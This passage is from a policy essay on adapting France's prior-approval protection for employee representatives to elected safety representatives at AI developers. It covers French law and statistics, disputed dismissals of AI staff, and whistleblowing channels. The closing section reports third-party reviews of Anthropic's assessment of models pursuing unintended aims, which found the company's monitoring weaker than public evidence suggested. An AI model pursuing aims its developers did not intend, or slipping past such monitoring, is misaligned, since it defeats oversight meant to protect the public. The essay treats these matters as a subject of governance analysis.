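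The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law on 7 June 2019. It reasoned that the constitution does not always require that an appeal suspend the decision, and that an employee who eventually wins is entitled to reinstatement and full compensation. The workforce remains represented because an alternate takes over from a dismissed committee member and a union can appoint a new delegate. The Conseil rejected the comparison with ordinary employees because every dismissal takes effect in the same way, when the employer posts the letter.

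That reasoning is fairly convincing when the dispute is about a job, but much less so when a representative is trying to get a particular danger dealt with. Reinstatement two years later does nothing about a model the company released in the meantime. The alternate could take up the matter, but might be deterred by what just happened to the person who first raised it. A legislature could largely fix this by making the employer wait a couple of weeks between approval and dismissal, so that an emergency judge has time to rule. French law instead sets a maximum wait, requiring the employer to carry out a disciplinary dismissal within a month of getting approval.

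### Reinstatement, compensation and penalties

French courts disagreed for years about what should happen when a minister or judge annulled an approval after the dismissal. According to Struillou, the Cour de cassation's labour chamber held in 1964 that the contract remained terminated, because the employer had relied on the inspector's permission and done nothing wrong. In 1973 its criminal chamber took the opposite view and treated refusal to reinstate the employee as an offence. A joint bench settled the matter in 1980, ruling that the annulment removed the basis for the dismissal and that an employer who then refused reinstatement had to pay for the harm. The law of 1982 made reinstatement a general right and let employees return before the employer's last appeal had failed.

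The employee has two months after learning of the annulment to ask for the job back. The employer must offer the same post, or an equivalent one with the same pay, grade and prospects if the old one no longer exists or someone else holds it. An elected representative also returns to office unless a new committee has been elected since, in which case they get six months' protection from dismissal instead. Union delegates have no automatic right to their old role, so Taoufik B. would have needed his union to appoint him again.

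Once the annulment of an approval is final, the employer must compensate the employee for the entire loss between dismissal and reinstatement. For an employee who does not want to return, the period ends when the two-month deadline for requesting reinstatement passes. Humery Frères objected to this rule after the minister approved Guérineau's dismissal in May 2009 and a court annulled the approval the following year. The company argued that it had obtained permission, had only a month to act on it, and now had to pay for the minister's error. The objection had some merit, but the employee was even less to blame. The employee can also claim damages from the state for an unlawful approval.

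The consequences are heavier for an employer who never gets approval. The dismissal is void, and the employee can ask an emergency judge for reinstatement and claim the lost wages. According to Caseau-Roche and Dorlet, an employee who does not go back receives roughly the pay due for the rest of the protected period, up to 30 months' worth. The employee also receives the usual severance payments and at least six months' pay because the dismissal was void.

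Dismissing a representative without approval is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of €3,750. A large AI developer could easily afford the fine and 30 months' salary. Having to take the representative back would probably worry it more, and the executive who signed the dismissal letter could go to prison.

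## How well has prior approval protected French representatives?

French inspectors approve more than four in five requests to dismiss a protected employee. The high approval rate alone does not show that the rule is weak, because employers have little reason to file requests they expect to lose, and many requests come from ordinary redundancies. But employers can negotiate a representative's departure, and prior approval does not stop them from holding back a representative's pay or promotion.

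### How many requests inspectors approve

Employers asked to dismiss 15,921 protected employees in 1997 and 12,680 in 1998, according to *Les licenciements de représentants du personnel en 1998* (2000), a bulletin from Dares, the labour ministry's statistics service. Dares' *Les licenciements des représentants du personnel en 1999* (2001) reports that the number rose to 15,265 in 1999. The decade's highest total was 18,804 in 1993, a bad year for jobs. Few representatives faced a request in any one year. French employees held about 550,000 mandates in the 1990s, and the employees named in the 1999 requests held 20,338 of them, or just under 4%.

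Most requests cited economic grounds, such as a redundancy plan. The ministry grouped all other grounds, including misconduct, poor performance and illness, in one category.

| Year | Economic requests | Approved | Other requests | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 12,430 | 88% | 3,491 | 73% |
| 1998 | 8,490 | 88% | 4,190 | 83% |
| 1999 | 10,283 | 88% | 4,982 | 85% |

The totals were higher in the early 2020s. The Ministère du Travail's *L’inspection du travail en France en 2021-2022* (2024) reports 24,601 decisions in 2021 and 22,534 in 2022. For 2023, the Direction générale du travail's *L’inspection du travail en France en 2023* (2025) reports 17,229 decisions, 83% of them approvals. These totals may include mutual departures and transfers to another company, so they are not exactly comparable with the 1990s figures.

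The ministry attributes the fall in 2023 partly to the new social and economic committees, which have fewer elected members than the bodies they replaced, and partly to a change of software. Companies had to set up the committees by the start of 2020, so the change of software probably explains more of a sudden drop three years later. The fall is poor evidence that employers have become more tolerant.

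### What the approval rate leaves out

The official figures cannot show how well the rule deters employers, because nobody counts those who give up before making a request. Suppose 100 employers want to dismiss a representative, 60 for sound reasons and 40 to be rid of a critic. If 35 of those 40 give up because they expect a refusal, the inspector receives 65 requests, approves the 60 sound ones and refuses the other 5. The approval rate is 92%, although the rule has prevented 40 dismissals. An inspector who approved almost anything could have the same rate.

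Redundancies also push the rate up. When a factory closes, representatives lose their jobs along with everyone else, and the inspector usually has little reason to refuse. In a survey of workplaces with at least 50 employees, 22% of managers said they had asked to dismiss a protected employee in the previous three years (Dares 2009). Of those managers, 28% also reported a large cut in staff, compared with 10% of managers who had made no such request.

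But some of the redundancies look doubtful. In services and retail, economic grounds accounted for 35% of dismissals of protected employees in 2002–2004 and only 12% of other dismissals. In industry and construction the two shares were almost equal, at 53% and 52%. Across all sectors, 38% of employers who cited economic grounds for dismissing a representative also said their business was growing. Dares suggests that some of them thought inspectors were more likely to approve a request made on economic grounds. Inspectors did approve such requests more often than those made on personal grounds, even when other circumstances were similar. Employers may therefore have used some of the approved redundancies in the official figures to remove critics.

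Inspectors approved a smaller share of dismissals when the representative belonged to a union. In 1999 they approved 78% of requests to dismiss members of the CGT, and 91% of requests to dismiss representatives who belonged to no union. About two-thirds of the requests in each group were for economic dismissals, so the type of request does not explain the difference. CGT members may have clashed with management more often, which would make it more likely that their dismissal was linked to their mandate, or their union may have helped them argue their case. Some of the non-union representatives worked for insolvent companies, where a refusal would achieve little. A safety representative at an AI developer would probably have no union at first, so the rules creating the office might need to provide a lawyer.

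### When the representative agrees to go

The ministry's statistics do not record what an employer and a representative said to each other before the dismissal request reached the inspector, so the ministry commissioned a field study from a sociologist and a lawyer. *Le licenciement des salariés protégés* (Correia and Maggi-Germain, 2006) examines twelve requests in two départements, Isère in the Alps and Hauts-de-Seine beside Paris. Five requests cited economic grounds, three misconduct and four medical unfitness, meaning that an occupational doctor had found the employee unable to do the job. The researchers carried out about forty interviews, speaking where they could to the representative, the employer, a member of the works committee and the inspector. They chose the requests for variety, so the study can show how such dismissals come about but not how common each kind is.

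Some representatives saw their dismissal as inevitable, others as an advantage. Correia and Maggi-Germain write that employees can help establish their own medical unfitness as a way out of a bad situation at work. They also treat financial settlements as a sign that the two sides negotiated the departure. In their view, these practices distort or bypass the law. Dares adds that an agreed redundancy lets representatives leave without any criticism of their work and without losing their unemployment benefit, as they would if they resigned.

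Medical unfitness has since become a common ground for dismissal requests. In 2025 inspectors received 4,042 such requests and approved 87% of them, according to the ministry's reply to *Blocage administratif lors du licenciement pour inaptitude de salariés protégés*, a written question from the deputy Bernhardt. In 1999 all non-economic grounds together had produced only 4,982 requests. Many of these employees are no doubt simply ill, but an employer can also obstruct a representative until their health gives way. The Conseil d'État treats such obstruction as a sign that the dismissal is linked to the mandate, and the inspector must refuse if it is. The ministry says such refusals are rare, at least where the doctor has ruled out any other post. Obstruction may be more common than the refusals suggest, because a representative who wants to leave has no reason to tell the inspector about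 it.

Agreed departures would also help explain why so few representatives appeal. Correia and Maggi-Germain report that only 1% to 2% of employees contested an approval, while almost a third of employers contested a refusal in 1999. Someone who has negotiated an exit has no reason to appeal. Others may give up because an appeal does not delay the dismissal. An employer that is refused approval has to keep paying a person it wanted to dismiss, which gives it a strong reason to contest the refusal.

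Some of the employees who accepted an approval of their dismissal would probably have won an appeal. In 1999, the minister overturned 31% of the approvals that employees appealed, compared with 25% of the refusals that employers appealed. If employees appealed only when they had a strong case, as they may have, the others would have won less often.

In 2023, 6% of decisions led to an appeal, close to the roughly 5% implied by the figures for 1999. Discipline accounted for 61% of the decisions under appeal in 2023 and economic grounds for only 11%, which suggests that the two sides rarely fight over redundancies. In 2024 the ministry handled 768 appeals and 614 court cases about protected employees, according to the Direction générale du travail's *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025).

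Negotiated exits are the most worrying part of the record for anyone who wants to copy the French model at AI developers. The law protects the mandate for the sake of the employees who voted, but the representative can give it up for money without the voters' consent. An AI developer could offer far more than a French manufacturer. The deciding authority could at least ask whether the company had promised the representative anything in return for leaving.

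### Pay and careers

An employer that cannot easily dismiss a representative can still deny them a pay rise. Bourdieu and Breda (2017), in *Under-Paid Shop Stewards*, looked for signs of this in the 2010 round of REPONSE, the labour ministry's survey of workplace relations. They found that shop stewards, by which they mean the union delegates who negotiate with management, earned around 10% less than colleagues of the same age and education. The 2004 round had shown the same gap.

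Union members without a mandate earned only about 4% less, so membership alone cannot explain the delegates' lower pay. Delegates earned least in companies where relations between management and staff were hostile, as one would expect if employers were punishing opponents or warning others not to follow them. Breda (2011), in *Les délégués syndicaux sont-ils discriminés ?*, suggests that discrimination may be one reason why French companies have relatively few union delegates, even though the law gives them considerable advantages. The gap could also arise without discrimination, because people whose careers have already stalled may be more willing to take on the role, and delegates may lose bonuses because of time spent on union duties. Bourdieu and Breda think it hard to attribute the lower pay to anything other than union responsibilities. A study that followed the same people before and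 after they took office would be more convincing than a comparison at one point in time.

Some delegates have proved discrimination in individual cases, and Bourdieu and Breda note that French companies have paid compensation to dozens of people after lawsuits. In 2013 the deputy André Chassaigne cited a gap of more than 10%, from a survey of 2,929 workplaces, in a written question to the labour minister titled *représentants du personnel*. He complained that blocked careers cost union activists still more.

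Representatives in the survey that Dares analysed were more worried about promotion than about dismissal. About a third (32%) said the mandate had held back their career, and 11% said it had helped. Only 7% said the mandate protected their job, while 12% said it threatened their job and 80% said it did neither. The survey reached only representatives from the main union or the majority list in each workplace. Even so, 7% is low for protected employees, perhaps because most of them had never come close to losing their jobs.

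The 10% gap concerns delegates who bargain with the employer, often over pay. A safety representative at an AI developer would not do that, but might delay a release worth far more than a pay rise. If the rules covered only dismissal, a manager could cut the representative's next bonus or stock award without prior approval. A legislature could require the company to show each year how the representative's pay had changed compared with the pay of colleagues in similar jobs.

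### What employers object to

Employers complain most about delay and cost. In the worst case Bernhardt describes, a representative is unfit for any post, but the inspector refuses the dismissal because of a link with the mandate. The ministry replied that such refusals occur only where the employer has seriously obstructed the representative. Inspectors refused about 525 requests to dismiss for unfitness in 2025, for all reasons combined, so there can be at most a few hundred such cases a year.

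The ministry's suggested alternatives are less convincing. It mentions a mutual departure, which requires the representative's consent, and termination by a court, which only the representative can request. The employer can apply again, but only if circumstances have changed. Bernhardt also asked how long these cases take on average, but the ministry gave no figure. The complaint about delay therefore seems fair, at least for small companies.

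Another objection is that the rule protects representatives who commit misconduct. Inspectors approved 85% of non-economic requests in 1999, which suggests that employers with a good case usually win. But like the overall approval rate, this figure covers only requests that were filed, so it misses any employer who gave up on proving misconduct and did not file. The 1990s figures also do not separate disciplinary requests from those based on illness.

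Some employees may also stand for election because they expect to lose their jobs. In 1999, of the 20,338 mandates held by people whom employers wanted to dismiss, only 185 were candidacies. This is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because anyone who stood for this reason and won would be counted as an elected representative.

Employers might reasonably worry that the outcome depends on which inspector they get. Correia and Maggi-Germain found that inspectors' decisions were partly subjective and were influenced by how they saw their own role. Average approval rates between 1997 and 1999 ranged from 78% in Lower Normandy to 91% in Poitou-Charentes, though different kinds of cases could account for much of that range, and most regions were close to the national average of 86%. The risk would be greater for AI developers. France has about 1,700 full-time inspectors, who each make around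 ten of these decisions a year and can learn from one another's cases. An authority that dealt only with a handful of AI developers might go years without a request, and its first decision could be about a representative trying to stop a release.

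## What happens now to AI developers' staff who raise safety concerns?

Several employees who raised safety concerns have lost their jobs, and they and their former employers disagree about why. Others have resigned in protest, which requiring prior approval for dismissals would not prevent. The largest developers now promise not to punish anyone for reporting a safety concern, but each company largely judges for itself whether it has kept that promise.

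### Disputed dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future, more powerful models. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's defences against theft by foreign governments were far too weak. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and HR gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking, because he had sent three outside researchers a planning document about safety and security. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had removed anything sensitive from the document before sharing it, and that such sharing was normal at the company. He also said the company had told him he would have got only a warning if not for the memo. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

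The dispute over the three people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 is similar. The company alleged that they had mishandled information, and they replied that they had followed the norms of the time. An outside authority settling such a case would have to find out whether other people had shared similar documents and kept their jobs, as well as consult the company's written rules. This is easier while the accused employee still works there and can point to examples.

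In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child exploitation, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male employee. CNN (2026) reports that she told the Wall Street Journal the accusation was "absolutely false", while OpenAI told the paper that the dismissal had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. A labour inspector could investigate an accusation like this without knowing anything about AI. But as an executive, Beiermeister would probably be ineligible for an office meant to represent staff to management.

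Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is suing it in a California state court. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety while developing its chatbot, Grok, and that it dismissed him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has collected press reports that xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. If those reports are accurate, Kim's complaint about neglect is plausible, but they do not show why he lost his job.

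Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics research team, left the company in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but Gebru said she had been fired. Three months later, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Google said Mitchell had broken its security rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

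In a more recent case, a Google DeepMind engineer of Palestinian heritage has told a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies dismissing him for his opinions. The case appears in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, grades nine developers. The index also mentions a Google sales employee in London who said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager's behaviour. A judge dismissed all three of her claims.

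The Future of Life Institute lists no public case of retaliation at Anthropic up to early June 2026. It lists none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral either, and it found no public whistleblowing policy at any of those three. The lack of public cases may only mean that nobody has gone to the press.

### Resignations and reorganisations

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and its competitors of gambling with people's lives. His post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The headline of Huamani's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives his time at the company as three years, but Coxon told Axios it was four months.

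Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years as a safety researcher. In January 2025 he called the race to build human-level AI "a very risky gamble", as Fortune (2025) reported. He did not say that OpenAI had pushed him out, so a labour inspector would have had no dismissal to examine. An elected representative might still have given him someone to approach before he left.

A company can also sideline people without dismissing them. In February 2026, Tech Brew relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose job was to keep the company's work true to its founding mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was wrapping up and he would become "chief futurist". By AIWI's count, OpenAI had disbanded two dedicated safety teams in under two years. A rule like the French one would let a representative on such a team refuse a transfer,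 but the company could still close the team.

Staff can evidently say in public that AI is dangerous and keep their jobs. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government to regulate the technology. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI's abilities were growing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them. Most of the disputed dismissals followed something more specific, such as an objection to one product or the sharing of internal documents. There are too few cases to be sure of this pattern, but if it holds, safety representatives would be at greater risk than staff who give general warnings, because their job would be to object to particular decisions.

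### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 letter by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried the letter's thirteen signatories. They asked companies to commit to four principles.

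One was to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop punishing such criticism by interfering with vested pay. Companies have made the most progress on this one. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. OpenAI told the institute that it uses such clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree not to criticise each other. Meta still enforces one against a former policy director who wrote a memoir.

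The letter also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Several developers accept anonymous reports, and OpenAI opened a hotline for them in April 2024, two months before the letter. But these reports go to the company, and staff who want to reach a regulator generally have to contact it separately.

Another principle was a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns with the public as well as the board, provided they protected trade secrets. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* calls open communication and constructive debate essential to the company. More than two years after the letter, Korbak and his co-signatories were still asking OpenAI to commit publicly to open debate, which suggests the policy had not reassured them.

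The most demanding principle was that companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. It is hard to tell how far any company accepts this principle. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the answer that their policies broadly protected disclosures to outsiders, such as journalists, when internal channels failed. But OpenAI added a note that mentioned only government agencies, and said elsewhere in the survey that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures. In 2026 the institute scored the companies out of ten on whether their policies protected responsible disclosure to the media, and gave Google 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. Google's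 score rests on what it told the institute, since it has published no such policy for Google DeepMind.

### Where a report goes

The table compares the channels at five developers, based on their published policies, their survey answers and the Future of Life Institute's scores. "None found" means the institute gave the developer no points, which it also does when it has no information.

| Company | Public policy | Who receives a report | Anonymous reports | Separate route for complaints about executives |
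|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | A manager, the personnel department, the legal team or a hotline | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees that policy | Yes, and investigators can reply | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code of conduct | Several recipients under that code | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | In part; its complaints policy is not public | Under planned rules, an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes, under the planned rules | None found |
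| xAI | No | A manager, the personnel department or the legal team | Yes, with no stated technical safeguards | None found |

Anonymous reports are more useful when investigators can reply to them. Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example reports anonymously that the team has skipped most of its hacking tests. An investigator will want to know which tests and where the records are. If the investigator cannot ask through the reporting system, the evaluator has to give up anonymity or let the matter drop. Even a good system does little to hide the evaluator's identity when only five people knew about the tests. Staff may also worry that the company will try to trace them. According to press reports collected by AIWI, OpenAI built a tool that used internal messages and email to identify who had access to leaked information.

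Anthropic's policy is narrower than the table may suggest. AIWI points out that it covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. An employee who thought those rules were too weak might have nothing to report. OpenAI's policy has a section on AI safety concerns as well as misconduct, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objects that its reporting channels run through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. The 2024 version of the policy (OpenAI, 2024) let staff go instead to a manager, who was the problem in the evaluator's case, or to the personnel department.

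A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for reports of catastrophic risk, send monthly updates to each person who reports, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. A serious concern should therefore reach the board, but the company could release a model before it does.

AI developers' written promises against retaliation are fairly strong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that they had set penalties for people who retaliate. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they also had a procedure for investigating claims of retaliation. xAI said its policy specified neither penalties nor a procedure. In its 2026 scores, which average 29 features of each policy, the institute gave Anthropic 5.7 out of ten, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. It found no company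 that checks for retaliation during the year after an investigation or has an outsider certify that its system works.

Internal policies against retaliation are hard to enforce. A company can discipline a middle manager who retaliates, but it is unlikely to discipline its chief executive for doing so. AIWI explains that internal policies rarely give employees rights that a court will enforce, because employment contracts usually state that the job remains at will.

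AIWI also warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not establish that internal reporting is riskier, because most people report internally first. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers reported internally, they would make up 95% of retaliation cases even if going to a regulator were just as risky.

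### Is fear of dismissal the main obstacle?

Fear of dismissal is an obstacle to raising safety concerns, but the public evidence does not show that it is the main one. Nobody has published a good survey of staff. AIWI and Coventry University designed one for employees of six developers, with questions on what stops people from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI was still inviting responses in June 2026. Developers could measure this themselves, but the Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies it graded a zero for tracking how well their reporting systems work.

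The signatures on the Right to Warn letter are some of the better evidence that staff fear retaliation. Four of the thirteen signatories worked at OpenAI at the time, and all four stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working at an AI developer. The letter says some signatories feared "various forms of retaliation", which could include lawsuits or lost equity as well as dismissal. AIWI has found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists, six of them about OpenAI and five about xAI.

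Some staff expect something milder than dismissal. One insider told campaigners for better whistleblowing policies that using the official channels would probably have subtle, indirect consequences. As in France, requiring prior approval for dismissals would not stop a company from passing over a representative for promotion. Another insider knew little about the company's procedure and felt uncomfortable asking about it. An elected representative would be easier to ask than the personnel department.

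There is better evidence that staff's concerns go unheeded. AIWI has published six cases of named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies, and in four the person complained internally before going outside the company. Kim says he complained to his supervisors repeatedly, and Aschenbrenner got his memo as far as the board. These people were willing to take the risk, but nobody with the power to act did what they wanted. Some of them may have been wrong about the danger, and AIWI did not ask the companies for their side.

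Lawsuits and lists of whistleblowers leave out staff who kept quiet for fear of losing a job or a visa, so they don't show how many did, and they make staff look braver than they probably are. AIWI's six cases are also unusually successful, since each had some effect on the company. According to AIWI, three of the people involved founded organisations, one still works for the company where they raised concerns, and one won in court but cannot find work.

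Employees with equity may keep quiet out of fear of dismissal, financial interest, or both. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, which takes six months, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Most of his colleagues have stayed longer. An employee dismissed shortly before a vesting date loses stock as well as a salary. Requiring prior approval for dismissal would protect a representative against that loss, but it would not influence someone who keeps quiet because a delayed release would lower the value of shares they already own.

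## What would an elected safety representative at an AI developer do?

A safety representative would listen to colleagues' safety concerns, check them against the company's records and put them to management in writing. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the representative could go to the board or a regulator. French representatives have long done much of this for complaints about pay and working conditions. Access to a model's test results and the power to delay its release would be new.

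### Which powers come from France

Postwar laws gave staff delegates most of their practical means, and a 1982 law strengthened them. *Droit social et Gestion du Personnel* (Lattes, 2021), a university course on French labour law, describes what delegates could do by the time the 2017 reform abolished them. They had 10 paid hours a month for their duties in companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 15 in larger ones. They could spend this time inside or outside the company, and could talk to colleagues at their workstations as long as they did not disrupt the work. The employer had to give them a room and meet them at least once a month. Refusing to meet them was a criminal offence.

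Delegates normally handed in their questions in writing two days before the monthly meeting. The employer had six days after the meeting to reply in writing, in a register that staff and labour inspectors could read. Works committees had a stronger right to a reply. According to Menu, the employer had to give the committee a reasoned decision on its proposals at the next meeting, and the committee could appeal to the public authorities if the employer rejected them.

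| Power | Origin in France | What it would mean at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting a concern | 1936 for individual complaints, 1946 for collective ones | Raising any safety concern, including one about harm to outsiders |
| Paid time | Postwar laws | Up to 20 hours a month |
| Free movement | Postwar laws, strengthened in 1982 | Access to other teams' people, test records and internal discussions |
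| A written answer | Postwar laws | An answer before the release, if one is near |
| Documents | Postwar laws, mainly for employment records and company accounts | Test plans, results and monitoring reports, which would be new |
| A route to the board | 1946, when works committee members gained non-voting seats at board meetings | A right to put an unresolved concern to the directors |
| A route to a regulator | Postwar laws, through the labour inspectorate | A public body that understands AI, which would be new |
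| Delaying a decision | Only indirectly, through the duty to consult works committees | A short hold on a release, which would be new |

The delegates' right to move freely around the workplace would need the most adaptation. A delegate walking through a factory can see that a machine has no guard, but a representative at an AI developer would learn little by walking past the evaluators' desks and would need permission to open other teams' files.

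### One concern at a company with 3,000 staff

Under the 1945 ordinance on works committees, in the amended form Menu described in 1965, a company with 2,001 to 5,000 employees had eight full committee members and eight alternates. Each full member could take up to 20 paid hours a month, or more in exceptional circumstances, and the company paid for time in committee meetings on top of that.

At an AI developer with 3,000 staff, this would mean eight representatives, one for every 375 employees, with up to 20 paid hours a month each. Together that is up to 160 hours, or roughly one full-time job. Under the later scale for staff delegates, the same company would have had about 18 delegates with 15 hours each, or 270 hours in total. Either way, the cost would be trivial for such a company. Twenty hours a month is enough for a representative to pursue one or two concerns, but far too little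 to supervise the testing of a model.

Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example works at this company, which plans to release its model on Thursday. On Monday afternoon the evaluator tells a representative, a security engineer, that the team has run only 40 of its 200 planned hacking tests. The representative checks the test log and confirms this, then asks two other evaluators about the odd results, both to check the story and to avoid pointing to one person. On Tuesday morning the representative sends management a one-page note to ask why the team skipped 160 tests, what explains the odd results, and who decided that the release could go ahead.

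The old French timetable would be too slow here. Works committees usually met once a month, members received the agenda at least three days beforehand, and the employer could wait until the following meeting to answer, so the evaluator might wait two months for a reply. An AI developer would need an urgent procedure, with a meeting within 24 hours and an answer before the release.

Under such a procedure, the head of testing goes through the log with the representative on Tuesday afternoon. On Wednesday management replies in writing that 110 of the missing tests repeat ones the previous model passed, and that a broken test environment produced the odd results. It agrees that the other 50 matter, so the team will run them by the following Wednesday, and the company moves the release to the day after that. The eight representatives meet and accept this, provided that one of them sees the 50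 results. The security engineer has used nine of their 20 hours on the matter, and nobody has named the evaluator.

The evaluator could also have been wrong. If another team had run the missing tests, the representative could have settled the matter on Monday evening without involving management.

Or management might reply that it has seen enough and will release the model on Thursday. The representatives can then record their disagreement and send the exchange to the directors and the regulator, but the company still releases the model. If the model later helps somebody break into a hospital's network, a dated document will show that managers knew which tests the team had skipped. The prospect of such a record would make some executives more careful, though others would be confident enough in the model not to mind.

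The evaluator in the example found a security engineer, but eight people elected by a workforce of 3,000 might include nobody who understands hacking tests. French works committees could set up working groups that included the company's own experts and technicians, who advised without a vote. Representatives at an AI developer would need the same right, and the experts would need some protection too, because a manager could punish them for helping.

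### Workers' interests and public safety

Staff delegates spoke for workers about the workers' own conditions. Lattes notes that in 1973 the Cour de cassation distinguished complaints, which staff delegates could present, from demands, which belonged to the union delegates. Unlike a missing machine guard, the evaluator's concern falls outside the staff delegates' role, because a model that can break into computer networks endangers the company's staff no more than anyone else.

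A lapse at Anthropic shows how a safety concern can differ from a workplace complaint. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. For the next eleven months, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026. An employee who had noticed it earlier would have had a serious safety concern but no complaint about pay, hours or working conditions.

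French law has since given representatives several rights to raise an alarm, and one of them does extend to the public.

The oldest procedure dates from 1982 and covers serious and imminent danger to people at work. A representative who learns of such a danger enters it in a special register, and the employer must immediately investigate with the representative. If they disagree about the danger or how to end it, the committee meets within 24 hours and the employer informs the labour inspector, who may attend. If the employer and a majority of the committee still disagree, the employer must refer the matter to the inspector, who can ask a judge for emergency measures. Employees who reasonably believe they are in such danger may stop work without punishment. The representative cannot order a machine to be stopped. Few concerns at an AI developer would qualify, but the procedure is a good model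 for urgent cases.

A 1992 law added an alert for attacks on personal rights. If a company restricts employees' rights or freedoms without justification, or more than its purpose requires, the representative can ask the employer to correct this. If the employer does not, the representative can ask the employment tribunal to end the violation immediately. The alert would help at a company that searched private messages to find out who had spoken to a representative. It protects people who raise safety concerns but does not directly address the danger they report.

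The alert for risks beyond the workplace comes from a law of April 2013 on public health and the environment. It lets employees and their representatives warn the employer if they believe in good faith that the company's products or manufacturing processes pose a serious risk to either. The employer must examine the situation with the representative and report what it will do. Under the original law, a representative who disagreed with the employer, or saw no action within a month, could go to the prefect, the state's senior official in the area. Later whistleblower laws have revised parts of this scheme.

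The 2013 law is the closest French precedent for the proposed office because it gives workplace representatives a role in protecting people outside the company, but it fits AI badly. The missing bioweapon filters might count as a risk to public health, if a court accepted that a model is a product under the law. A model that helps thieves break into banks probably would not count. A month is also far too long to wait before a release, and prefects probably lack expertise in machine learning. A legislature would do better to include harm to outsiders in the representative's remit from the start.

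Assigning representatives this duty would not give the employees who elect them a reason to care about it. Employees who own shares could vote out a representative who delays a profitable release, and the people whom a dangerous model would harm have no vote.

For this reason the representative should make sure that what staff have seen reaches people who can act on the public's behalf, such as directors or a regulator, rather than claim to speak for the public. This favours giving representatives broad rights to information and much narrower rights to make decisions.

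### What the representative would need to see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has several times read material that Anthropic does not publish. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was based only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A safety representative ought to ask about such monitoring, but one who had read only the public report would have thought too well of it.

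The public version of the same report also said that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic uses early warning thresholds to decide when a risk needs closer attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

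METR reached these judgements without running the unreleased models, and did not ask to run them. It relied on the models' test scores, figures from training, and conversations with researchers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) dealt with an earlier report, from February, and drew on internal monitoring results and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

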